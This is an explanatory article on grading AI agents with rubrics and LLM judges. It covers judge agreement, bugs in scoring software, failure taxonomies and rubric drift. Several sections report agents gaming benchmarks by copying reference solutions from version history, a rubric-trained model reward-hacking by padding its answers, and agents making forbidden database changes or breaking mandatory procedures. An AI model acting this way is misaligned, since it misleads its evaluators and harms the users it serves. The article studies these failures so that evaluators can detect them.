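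One alternative is to compare an LLM judge with the people it would replace. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, had two to five human ratings of each student answer. For each of 103 criteria, they replaced one person's ratings with an LLM's and checked whether Krippendorff's alpha fell. This accounts for some criteria being harder to agree on than others. But if the people barely agree with each other, a poor judge can easily pass.

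How much agreement is enough also depends on what the score is for. A judge that misses 30% of failures may be good enough to show that one agent fails twice as often as another, provided it misses the same share of each agent's failures. The same judge would be a poor way to decide whether the output of a single run is safe to send to a customer.

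## How consistent graders have been, and whether they were right

LLM judges usually give the same verdict when they grade the same work again. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this on SWE Atlas, their benchmark for coding agents, by having Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers about codebases five times each. All five verdicts matched on 99.2% of 510 items, and the average kappa between runs was 0.983.

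Graders gave conflicting verdicts on only about four of the 510 items. Those conflicts imply an error rate of at least about 0.2%, but the true rate could be much higher.

### Replacing one judge with another

Agreement falls when a different model does the grading. On 1,306 SWE Atlas verdicts, kappa was 0.837 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 0.746 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.739 between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the agreement to their criteria, each of which checks one thing and needs no outside context. They had also removed any criterion that at least two of three experts considered invalid, overly prescriptive or ambiguous, so the models did not grade the most disputed criteria.

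Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed less when Rao and Callison-Burch had them grade three commercial research agents. Each criterion had a weight from 1 to 3:

| Weight | Pairs of verdicts | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 |
| 2 (supporting point) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| 3 (core finding) | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 |

The judges disagreed most on minor details, which affect a weighted score least. But they also disagreed on about a fifth of the core findings.

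In 452 of the 600 disagreements (75%), Gemini 3 Flash marked the criterion as met and Sonnet 4.5 marked it as unmet. OpenAI's agent therefore scored 62.0% with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 77.1% with Gemini 3 Flash. Google's agent beat it with either judge, but scored only 69.2% with Sonnet 4.5. If one team had graded OpenAI's agent with Gemini 3 Flash and another had graded Google's with Sonnet 4.5, comparing their scores would have put the agents in the wrong order. Subtracting a fixed amount from Gemini 3 Flash's scores wouldn't fix this, because the difference between the judges was 15 points for OpenAI's agent, 12 for Google's and 4 for xAI's.

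The judges agreed most on the weakest agent, xAI's, with a kappa of 0.654. For Google's, which had the highest scores, kappa was 0.398 overall and 0.314 on core findings. Raw agreement followed the same pattern, so the way kappa treats common verdicts doesn't fully explain the difference. Judges probably disagree more on strong reports because these have more borderline cases and fewer omissions that any grader would notice. Three agents are too few to establish a trend, but a judge tested on last year's agents may be less consistent on better ones.

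Rankings on single questions were much less stable than the overall ranking. The two judges put all three agents in the same order on only 15 of the 65 questions and chose the same winner on 57% of them.

Nobody checked the 600 disputed verdicts, so this experiment can't show whether Sonnet 4.5 was too strict or Gemini 3 Flash too lenient. But if every criterion has a right answer, the two judges together made at least 600 mistakes in 5,586 verdicts, or about 11%.

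### Judges compared with people

On 200 SWE Atlas gradings, Opus 4.5 agreed most closely with the human graders, with a kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. Raghavendra and colleagues so chose Opus 4.5 as the benchmark's judge. The 0.88 may be slightly too high, because they used the same 200 gradings to choose the judge and to measure it. Opus 4.5 also wrote some of the answers, and the researchers didn't report whether it favoured its own.

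Agreement has been similar on other benchmarks. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a user's phone, the judge matched the human labels on 95.7% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. Two people each labelled a separate set of 50 runs, so their agreement with each other is unknown.

*PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, measured how closely two human graders agreed with each other and with the benchmark's judge on 48 samples. The human graders' scores were within 0.25 of each other on 47 samples, but the judge's score was within 0.25 of their average on only 33. The human graders used the same rubric and evidence as the judge, so vague criteria alone can't explain the gap.

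A high average can hide a criterion that the judge usually gets wrong. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry test, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders on 81% of verdicts overall. But on one of the 27 criteria, which gave credit for a partial explanation of ionization energy, it matched them for only five of 32 students. Kappa was −0.385, well below chance, and the judge tended to give credit where the graders had given none. The rubric had a separate criterion for the full explanation, so the graders may have used the partial one only for students who missed the full one. If so, a sentence saying this in the criterion might have prevented most of the errors.

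Overall agreement also doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes are harmless. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared two judges on 62 customer-service runs, one generic and one using a rubric written by a model. Each wrongly failed eight runs, but the generic judge wrongly passed nine and the judge with the rubric wrongly passed six. Those three fewer wrong passes raised accuracy from 73% to 77%. Three runs are weak evidence that the rubric helps in general, and it barely helped on an online-shopping benchmark, where the generic judge wrongly passed 23 of 47 failed runs and the judge with the rubric wrongly passed 22.

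### Failures that leave evidence, and failures of judgment

If an agent's report describes a check that the agent never ran, a grader can confirm this by comparing the report with the code. But suppose an agent's simulation contradicts a published result because of a tenfold error in units, and the agent announces a discovery. To call this a failure of scepticism, the grader has to decide that a competent researcher would have suspected the code.

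Both cases come from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 800 runs in which agents carried out research projects from the first idea to the final paper. Fei and colleagues built a list of 45 failure patterns by reading runs. Three experts then labelled 50 of the runs and revised the definitions over five rounds, ending with a kappa of 0.85. Like MAST's 0.88, this is agreement among people who had worked out the definitions together.

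The paper found that experts could decide more reliably whether a failure had occurred when a file or log contained the evidence than when they had to judge the agent's reasoning. For this reason, it treats its figures for the category covering depth of thought and adaptability as less certain. It doesn't report agreement between experts for each category, so the size of the difference is unknown.

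The files mattered to LLM judges too:

| Judge | Failures found | Reported failures that matched human labels | Kappa, 45 patterns | Kappa, four root causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, transcript only | 63.5% | 70.2% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Agentic judge with all files | 80.7% | 85.4% | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The benchmark's own scoring model gave full marks to the report with the invented check because it never compared the report with the code. The files may not account for all of the improvement, since the agentic judge also had a detailed rubric and a program that rejected thin analyses.

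That program could also have encouraged the judge to report problems in sound work. The instructions asked for 25 to 40 problems per run, and the program normally rejected an analysis with fewer than 28. About 15% of the patterns it reported weren't in the human labels. That is a lower share than the simpler judge's, but a team copying this design should test it on some flawless work.

Separate figures for different kinds of judgment come from *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026). Im and a colleague labelled 120 customer-service runs without seeing each other's answers or any automatic score. They answered three questions about each run:

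| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the task correctly? | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Was the agent right to change the database, or to leave it alone? | 75.0% | 0.48 |
| Did the agent follow company policy? | 65.0% | 0.32 |

The annotators then met to clarify the policy question and decided to judge the situation at the end of the conversation, ignoring mistakes the agent had already corrected. When they relabelled the runs separately, raw agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa was 0.31. Both had started answering "yes" more often, so they would have agreed more often by chance. Judged by raw agreement alone, the clarification would have seemed to work.

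None of the four main automatic graders that Im tested on this question did better than a grader that answered "yes" every time. The policy labels are doubtful, though, so it would be unfair to blame a grader for matching them poorly.

### When maintainers review merged code again

Experienced people disagree even about work that has already passed review. In March 2026, METR followed up its small review of code changes with a larger one by four maintainers of the three open-source projects involved. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI.

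The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which had previously been merged. If that reflects their strictness, even an agent that always wrote mergeable code would score about 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. An acceptance rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%, meaning that the maintainers accepted the model's changes half as often as the human ones.

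After this adjustment, which holds the AI changes to the same standard as the human ones, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the benchmark's automatic tests. The standard error was 2.7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The adjustment assumes that the maintainers were as likely to reject a good AI change as a good human one, and it doesn't account for bad changes they accepted. The 68% is also a rough estimate because it is based on 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so the model's adjusted score of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

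Part of the 32% rejection rate has causes other than inconsistency. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks on the old code, and a project's standards may have changed since it merged the code. No maintainer reviewed the same change twice, so the study can't separate a reviewer's own inconsistency from differences between reviewers.

Many of the disagreements seem to have been about borderline changes. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. For changes this close, a small difference in strictness can reverse a yes/no decision. The bankers who graded financial work reached a kappa of 0.82, but they were checking specific criteria, many of which stated the expected answer. A maintainer deciding whether to merge a change has to combine many such judgments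 and then apply a personal threshold.

Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after a reviewer objects. The gap with the automatic tests therefore doesn't mean that the agents couldn't have produced mergeable code.

### A consistent judge that passed forbidden actions

In Im's study, an airline's AI agent cancelled a booking at a customer's request, although the airline's policy didn't allow it, and the conversation ended politely. The benchmark failed the run because the final database was wrong, but an LLM judge that read the conversation passed it.

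Im ran two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 90 airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, for a total of 2,160 runs. GPT-4.1 mini then judged every transcript twice. Its two verdicts matched on 98.2% of runs, but its final verdict matched the benchmark's on only 56.2%. These counts follow from Im's figures:

| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark passed | 1,136 | 17 |
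| Benchmark failed | 929 | 78 |

The judge passed 92% of the runs that the benchmark failed. A grader that passed every run would have matched the benchmark 53% of the time, almost as often as the judge did. Kappa between the judge and the benchmark is only about 0.07. The 98.2% agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because two graders that each randomly pass about 95% of runs would agree on roughly 90%.

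The benchmark isn't always right either, which is why Im collected human labels for 120 runs and weighted them to represent all 2,160. After weighting, the benchmark agreed with the human labels in 82% of runs about whether the agent had handled the task correctly. The judge agreed with them in 58%, and calling every run correct would have agreed in 57%. The benchmark failed nine of the 55 runs that the annotators considered right in every respect.

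In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a change to the database that it should have refused to make. The judge passed all 11. Im suspected that the judge had missed something because the experiment shortened long transcripts, so Im repeated the test with full transcripts, with and without the policy document, and added two stronger models:

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
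|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

Giving the two weaker models the policy made almost no difference, which suggests that the original judge's mistakes didn't come mainly from lacking it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, caught five of the 11 forbidden changes without the policy and all 11 with it. But with the policy it also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs, a problem that a test using only forbidden changes would have missed.

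The simple rule in the table doesn't use a model. For each task, it uses only one fact from the benchmark's answer key: whether the agent should change the database at all. It then checks the log for whether the agent did, and fails the run if the two don't match.

The rule was bound to catch all 11 forbidden changes, because Im counted a run among them only if the agent had made a change that the answer key didn't expect, and the rule flags every such run. A better test is the 53 runs in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The rule caught 24 of them, compared with 40 for the benchmark, 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy and six for GPT-4.1 mini without it. In 25 of the 29 runs that the rule missed, the agent should have changed the database but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

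Im suggests that a company could apply the rule to a live service by recording whether each type of request should lead to a change. That would work for requests that the company always grants or always refuses. It wouldn't have caught the airline cancellation, because the same request is allowed for some tickets and forbidden for others. Somebody would have to work out the right decision for each booking, which is the hard part of the agent's job.

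These judges gave one verdict on the whole run, with no list of criteria. A judge might do better with a rubric that has separate questions for whether the agent changed the booking and whether the policy allowed it, but Im didn't test this.

A judge can also go wrong because the software around it leaves out evidence. In some of Im's runs, a model had to approve each change before the agent could make it, but the software showed this model only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail run, the order's status appeared at character 950, so the model rejected a legitimate change five times, and the run ended without the change being made. The LLM judge also passed that run.

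### Errors in the scoring software

Scores can be wrong even when the grading rule is sound, because the software that runs the grader, stores its verdicts and adds them up can introduce errors. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), Liu recalculated results from the published files of two leaderboards, tau2-bench's and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), without running any agents. Each error Liu found had produced a believable number and no error message.

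HAL compares Generalist, a general-purpose agent program, with Tool-Calling, a program written for an airline customer-service benchmark. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower across nine models. A reader could easily have concluded that general-purpose agents do worse at specialized work.

The benchmark grades a run only if the agent uses a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated customer sends a closing signal. Generalist often sent a last message and exited without either, so the grader never started and the software stored a score of zero. HAL had graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's. When Liu graded the ungraded runs with the benchmark's rule, Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the two programs tied.

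Most of the gain came from tasks that only required the agent to look something up. The benchmark passes those if the database is unchanged, so an agent using any program can pass them by doing nothing. But Generalist also improved from 28% to 33% on tasks that required a change, and it had made the right change in 23 of the ungraded runs. The tie is also an average, and Generalist was behind with eight of the nine models before the correction and with seven after it.

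A team grading with a rubric would make the same mistake if its software recorded a missing verdict as "unmet". Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that the grader graded. Readers who saw a score of "30%, with 51% of runs graded" would have had reason not to compare the two programs.

HAL's stored traces had a different problem. To work out the correct final database, the benchmark's grader carries out the right actions in the same simulated system the agent used, and the system added those actions to the agent's list. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records the agent had used no tools, but the list showed the complete correct sequence. An LLM judge reading such a trace could credit the agent with the grader's work.

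Removing the extra actions from the end of each record doesn't solve this, because some are in the middle. The reliable solution is for the software to label every action with who performed it.

Liu also found that HAL had counted some model calls twice when it calculated costs. The reported cost was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run listed at $149.98 had actually cost $74.99. Because the error did not affect all runs equally, it could change the order of agents by cost, and a comparison of accuracy and cost could favour the wrong agent.

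Regrading old runs with new software can introduce errors. On tau2-bench's telecom tasks, the software checks the agent's name to decide whether the simulated customer should have tools. It didn't recognize the name in four older files, so it rebuilt the system without those tools, and every action by the customer failed. The software printed a warning for each failed call but still produced scores, which were 59 to 82 percentage points lower than the originals. Liu recommends that such software stop if too many of the repeated actions give a different result.

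Even a correct update to the grading software can change a ranking. When tau2-bench's developers fixed the grading of its banking tasks, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth, though its runs hadn't changed. The developers announced the fix and published the scores from before and after it. Every published score should include the version of the grading software, so that readers don't mistake a change in the software for a change in the agent.

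Liu reported the HAL errors on September 3, 2026. Within five weeks, HAL's maintainers had reproduced all three and added warnings to the site, but by early November they hadn't corrected the stored scores and traces. Liu's audit also needed a correction, because it had at first counted a run as graded only if the grader's actions came at the end of the record, so it missed 73 graded Generalist runs where they came in the middle.

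## Failures the rubric does not name

A grader can be consistent and accurate on every criterion and still give full marks to a run that went badly wrong, because no criterion covers what went wrong. METR warned of this gap in its own five categories, and longer lists have it too. The expense spreadsheet from earlier sections illustrates four ways in which a failure can escape:

| How the failure escapes | Example |
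|---|---|
| No category fits it | The agent deletes last quarter's spreadsheet to avoid a clash of file names |
| A broad category covers too much | The grader records "incomplete sheet" whether the agent never opened the marketing file or opened it and forgot to save the result |
| It happens outside what the grader checks | The sheet is perfect, but the agent read payroll files that it had no permission to open |
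| The agent meets the wording without doing the work | To satisfy "totals are live formulas", the agent enters =1240000+0 |

### No category fits

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* compares its own list of 65 failure types with MAST's 14 modes. Of its 1,196 failures from GitHub, 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. MAST describes failures in teams of agents that message one another, whereas many of the GitHub failures came from tools, interfaces and infrastructure. For example, MAST has modes for withholding information and skipping a check, but neither fits a failure in which an outside service changes its interface and starts to reject valid requests.

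The 63% comes from matching the types on one list with the modes on the other. A separate, one-by-one inspection of 50 randomly chosen failures found that MAST couldn't express 39 of them, compared with 33 according to the matching. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 (kappa of about 0.32), so the exact share is uncertain, but it is well above half by both methods. MAST also makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents than the longer list does, so the gap is due more to using MAST outside its subject than to its quality.

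### One category, 163 groups

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, measured how much a broad category can hide. They had a language model build 347 new test environments from 14 benchmark tasks, and ran 22 combinations of model and agent software. For each failure, the language model explained what the agent did or left out, when, under what condition, and what would have corrected it. The program then grouped failures with similar causes and wrote a description for each group. A description was accepted only if it fitted every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside the group. The 1,244 explained failures formed 565 groups, and 536 of those had an accepted description.

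Huang and colleagues also sorted 961 of the failures into eight fixed categories. The "incomplete" category held 264 failures, which the other method had spread over 163 groups. In one of those groups, the agent kept planning a necessary call but never made it. In another, it kept researching until the run ended and never created the file it was supposed to deliver. A limit on research time might fix the second problem but not the first.

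Only five of the 961 failures fit no category on the fixed list. By that measure the list looks almost complete, although its largest category is little help in deciding what to fix. Huang and colleagues consider the fixed categories useful for broad coverage and their own descriptions useful for separating specific mechanisms. The descriptions identify the action or omission behind an outcome that the fixed list would only label "incomplete".

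The number 163 depends on how strictly the program separates groups, so it isn't a count of natural kinds. The 961 failures formed 505 groups at the setting used for this comparison and 665 at a stricter one. Without the rule that keeps groups distinct, the failures formed only 23 groups, one of which held 650 failures. The descriptions seem mostly sound. Two people checked 30 failures, each paired once with its own description and once with a similar one from another group. On average, they accepted 90% of the right descriptions and rejected 83% of the wrong ones.

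### Good outcomes reached the wrong way

The customer-service benchmark tau2-bench checks the final database and what the agent finally tells the customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) also checked the traces against the procedures the agent had been told to follow. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedure.

Many of these breaches were small. The most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. In 11 instances, the agent did a sum itself instead of using the calculator tool as required, and in the published example the sum was right. The 83% therefore doesn't measure how often successes were dangerous. The model also dates from 2024. But the same blind spot would hide an agent that skipped a required confirmation and happened to guess the customer's wishes correctly.

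*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run in which an agent reaches the right end state by breaking a mandatory rule, and objects to benchmarks that count such runs as successes. It also points out that a success after 20 exchanges with a customer scores the same as one after three. Breaking a mandatory rule calls for a blocker on the trace, while needing too many exchanges may only call for a deduction of a few points or a separate measure of the customer's effort.

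### Passing without doing the work

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to audit 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They were looking for agents that had exploited weaknesses like the hackable criteria described earlier, which an agent can satisfy with the wrong content. A run counted as a violation only if the trace showed how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating affected its grade or was meant to.

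The worst results were on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to fix or extend real software. In many violations, the agent found the reference solution in the project's version history. In this table, a task counts if any passing attempt at it was a violation:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
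| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A weakness that hardly affected one model's results determined most of a later model's. Violation rates then fell with the newest models, so better agents don't always cheat more. Part of the fall occurs because an agent that stops copying may fail the task, and failed tasks aren't counted in its row. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67%.

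These rates are less exact than they look. Luo and colleagues didn't give every model the same access to the network and the version history. Two of them labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. One of the two was consistently stricter.

Written criteria can be abused in the same way, especially when developers use the score to train a model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%.

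The criteria caused this because about 90% of the points rewarded an answer for including something, such as a particular medical fact. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and the share of these criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. It did worse on criteria about what an answer should leave out. It could meet some of the safety criteria by adding a stock sentence about consulting a doctor. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that training pushes a model this way because, in a weighted sum, points from several easy criteria make up for missing a critical one.

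*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to watch for this during training. A stronger judge from a different model family grades the same answers, and the developer tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. This catches answers that the training judge wrongly credits, but not answers that meet a bad rubric, because both judges use the same criteria. To catch those, a team needs people or models that haven't seen the rubric to compare some of the answers.

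### Why graders use old labels for new failures

A grader with a closed list of failure modes has to choose one of them. New failures often have a familiar result, such as a missing file or a wrong number, so an existing label usually seems reasonable. Earlier sections gave two examples of labels that graders stretched this way, "calculation mismatch" and "failure to follow instructions or the plan". On a rubric of yes/no criteria, the grader can't record the new failure at all. In both cases the form is completely filled in, so nobody reading the results can tell that something is missing.

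An "other" label lets the grader record a failure without forcing it into a category that doesn't fit, but if no description is required, the label soon becomes another catch-all. Requiring a description discourages lazy use by making "other" slightly more work than an existing label that fits, and the rubric's author can group the descriptions later. A useful description covers what happened, where in the trace it happened, what harm it did, and why the nearest existing category doesn't fit.

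*RISED* (Wang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses rubrics to choose training data for agents. An LLM judge tags each run with behaviours from a fixed list. If it sees a behaviour that isn't on the list, it can invent a name with the prefix "discovered", which it must then define in one sentence. The prompt forbids synonyms for existing names, because "ends task early" and "premature termination" would otherwise look like two behaviours.

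Invented names made up less than 1% of the names the judge returned, but the list may still have been less than 99% complete. Under the prompt, the judge had to use existing names wherever they matched and report only the two to four most frequent problems in a failed run, so it would often leave out a new failure that happened once. The software then matched the returned names to the fixed list by spelling. This method suits a system that needs comparable tags for thousands of runs, but a team looking for new failures should keep the invented names and read their definitions.

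Before the main experiment, Wang and colleagues had a model read 200 runs from each of four environments twice, once with RISED's list of 59 behaviours and once free to name any behaviour. The free reading produced 1,565 names, which they grouped into 60 clusters. They added the clusters that had no equivalent on the list, bringing it to 82 behaviours. Many of the missing behaviours were good ones, because the original list came from a weak model that rarely succeeded.

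Failures recorded under "other" also need a scoring rule. The simplest is to leave them out of the score and publish how many runs had at least one. If an entry describes serious harm, a person should review the run before anyone relies on its score.

### Estimating what is missing

Suppose a team has read 100 failures and sorted them into 20 kinds, and six of those kinds have only one example. The Good–Turing rule estimates that about 6% of further failures will be of kinds that the team hasn't seen. I. J. Good published the rule in 1953, in a paper on the frequencies of species, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) gives it as

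$$\hat M_0=\frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

Here $\Phi_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of failures read.

This works because each of the 100 failures can be treated as the last one read and compared with the other 99. Exactly six are of a kind not found among the others, so a failure read after 99 others is of a new kind 6% of the time. The next failure the team reads will follow 100 others, so its chance of being a new kind is also about 6%.

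The 6% is a share of failures, so if a fifth of the agent's runs fail, about 1.2% of runs will contain a new kind of failure. It doesn't show how many kinds are missing, since one unseen kind or 50 could account for it. Another estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, also uses the number of kinds seen twice. If there are three of those, it suggests that at least $6^2/(2\times3)=6$ kinds are missing. Neither number measures how serious the missing failures are.

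With 100 failures, the estimate is rough. If the expected number of single examples is six, chance alone could easily produce any number from two to 11. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the same rule to facts missing from a model's training data, gives a 95% confidence bound on the error. For 100 samples, the bound is about 52 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful, and reducing it to five points takes about 10,000 samples. The typical error is much smaller than these worst-case bounds.

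Software testers have used the rule for some time. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to make it misbehave. Böhme treated each input as an animal and each behaviour it triggers as a species, and tested the estimates on six open-source programs, using more than eight months of computing time. The errors were reasonably low and shrank as the number of inputs grew. This was encouraging because the fuzzer chose new inputs based partly on earlier results, which breaks the rule's assumption of random sampling.

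A tester can use the result to decide when to stop. If a long campaign has found no security hole, the chance that the next input reveals one is at most the chance that it triggers something new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits this estimate to attackers with similar or smaller resources and a similar or less efficient tool. The estimate does not cover someone who searches differently, because they are sampling from a different population.

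A new model or a new kind of task makes the estimate unreliable for the same reason. The rule assumes that the next failure comes from the same mix as the first 100. A new model may never make the old model's most common mistakes, and it may often make one that the old model couldn't. In ProbeAgent, only 27 of the 565 groups contained failures from more than one combination of model and agent software, although the combinations were also tested on somewhat different tasks. The jump in violations from 24% to 73% on SWE-Bench Pro came from changing the model while keeping the tasks the same.

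After such a change, the team can test the old list directly. If the team reviews 50 of the new model's failures and five fit no existing kind, the list misses about 10% of that model's failures. The team should then start a new Good–Turing count.

The estimate can also be wrong when nothing has changed. If the 100 failures come from ten attempts at each of ten tasks, the same mistake will recur within a task, so few kinds will have only one example and the estimate will be too low for other tasks. Taking one failure per task avoids this. Readers who start from a list will also tend to put strange failures into familiar categories, which leaves fewer kinds with only one example and lowers the estimate.

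The estimate depends just as much on how finely the team divides failures. In ProbeAgent's full set, 361 of the 1,244 failures were alone in their group, which would give an estimate of 29%. At the stricter setting for separating groups, it would be about 40%. Neither is a sound forecast, because ProbeAgent built new tasks to reproduce failures it had already found. Since the same failures can give different estimates, any such estimate should come with the definitions used to group the failures.

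### Criteria drift

Even people who write rubrics carefully change their minds about what counts as a failure once they start grading. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine experienced programmers use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's grades into automatic checks. The programmers graded the output of a language model that extracted names of people, companies and other entities from tweets.

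Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met new types of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them started with a rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke it, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to output that seemed fine, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

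The paper describes a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. It argues that more time might not have solved this, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. The study can't establish how common the problem is, since it covered only nine people in short sessions on one simple task. But in a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), evaluators also added and refined criteria after looking at outputs, and the same happened when language models wrote the criteria.

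That study also asks whether such changes improve the criteria or whether evaluators are fitting them to the quirks of a few outputs. Hasanbeig and colleagues, who call EvalGen the closest precedent for their own work on rubrics, summarize part of its finding by saying that some criteria exist only relative to the outputs observed. A rubric author can't write such criteria before seeing the outputs, so some fitting is unavoidable.

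Adding a criterion after seeing a new failure usually improves a rubric. Relaxing a criterion deserves more suspicion, because the reason may just be that agents keep failing it. The change from "all" to "most" could mean that the original rule was too strict for tweets, or that two tired people had got used to bad output. As with repairs based on agents' attempts, the author should be able to justify the new rule by referring to the task itself.

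### Deciding what to add

Reading to saturation once, before writing the rubric, doesn't protect against drift or new models. A team needs a routine for finding new failures while the rubric is in use:

1. Pick a fixed share of runs at random, including runs with full marks. Jarmak's advice to read apparent successes matters most here, because a failure that the rubric misses often leaves the score high.
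2. Give them to somebody who hasn't seen the scores and doesn't have the rubric at hand, and ask what went wrong.
3. Compare the notes with the verdicts. The share of full-mark runs with a failure worth recording is an estimate of how much the rubric misses.
4. Group the unmatched notes with the entries under "other", and decide which groups should become failure modes.

At 20 runs a week, a failure that occurs in 1% of runs would turn up about once every five weeks. Two similar entries may be months apart, so the notes are worth saving.

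*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* has a clear rule for step 4. Its researchers added a failure type only when several GitHub records showed the same mechanism and no existing type covered it. They merged labels that described the same mechanism, and split a label when similar-looking failures differed in cause, in the evidence that would reveal them, or in repair. After every change, they rechecked the records they had already coded, and they froze the list only when a recheck turned up no more recurring failures without a type.

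Requiring several examples before adding a criterion keeps one-off errors out of the rubric, but it is too slow for severe failures such as deleting a customer database, where one case is enough. In less obvious cases, an explanation that sounds right for one run is weak grounds for a new criterion. ProbeAgent tests such explanations by building new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting, then running the same agent on them. It treats the failure as a habit of the agent if at least three new tasks are available and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them. Of the 119 explanations that reached this test, 20 met that standard. The error recurred less often for 26 and not at all for 48, and the other 25 had too few tasks.

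Adding a criterion against an exploit may only lead agents to a different exploit. Luo and colleagues describe three repairs in which they blocked the route an agent had used to reach protected information. They found that blocking a recorded route isn't enough, because the same information can remain available by another. Replaying the old exploit would make the repair look successful even if another route were open, so they also ran agents on the repaired task from scratch and audited the new passes by the original standard. No attempt they evaluated got past the final versions. They don't yet accept a repaired task for reuse if no agent can pass it honestly, since the repair may have made it impossible.

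### Version numbers and regrading

Every change to the criteria, weights or definitions should produce a new version of the rubric, and every score should carry its version number. Agreement figures, such as kappa, also apply only to the version they were measured on. Jarmak points out that revising a definition invalidates the earlier estimate of how well a judge agrees with people on that category.

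When a team adds a criterion to a rubric, it needs to regrade old runs to compare the old and new agents on that criterion. Suppose a rubric has 20 points in January, and by June the team has added a five-point criterion requiring the agent to open only files it has permission to open. The new agent meets it in 60% of runs, and a regrade of the January runs shows that the old agent met it in 40%.

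| Agent | Version 1 (20 points) | Version 2 (25 points) |
|---|---|---|
| January's agent | 16 (80%) | 18 (72%) |
| June's agent | 16 (80%) | 19 (76%) |

If the team published January's score under version 1 and June's under version 2, the agent would seem to have gotten worse, with its score falling from 80% to 76%. Regrading shows that it did equally well on the old criteria and better on the new criterion. Publishing scores under both versions for at least one period lets readers see how much of any change comes from the rubric.

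Regrading old runs takes little work if the team has saved the traces and output files. The team may need to grade only the new criterion, provided the grader judges it in a separate call. If the grader reads several criteria at once, adding one can change its verdicts on the others, so all of them need regrading. With thousands of old runs, regrading a random sample will give a good estimate of the average change in scores.

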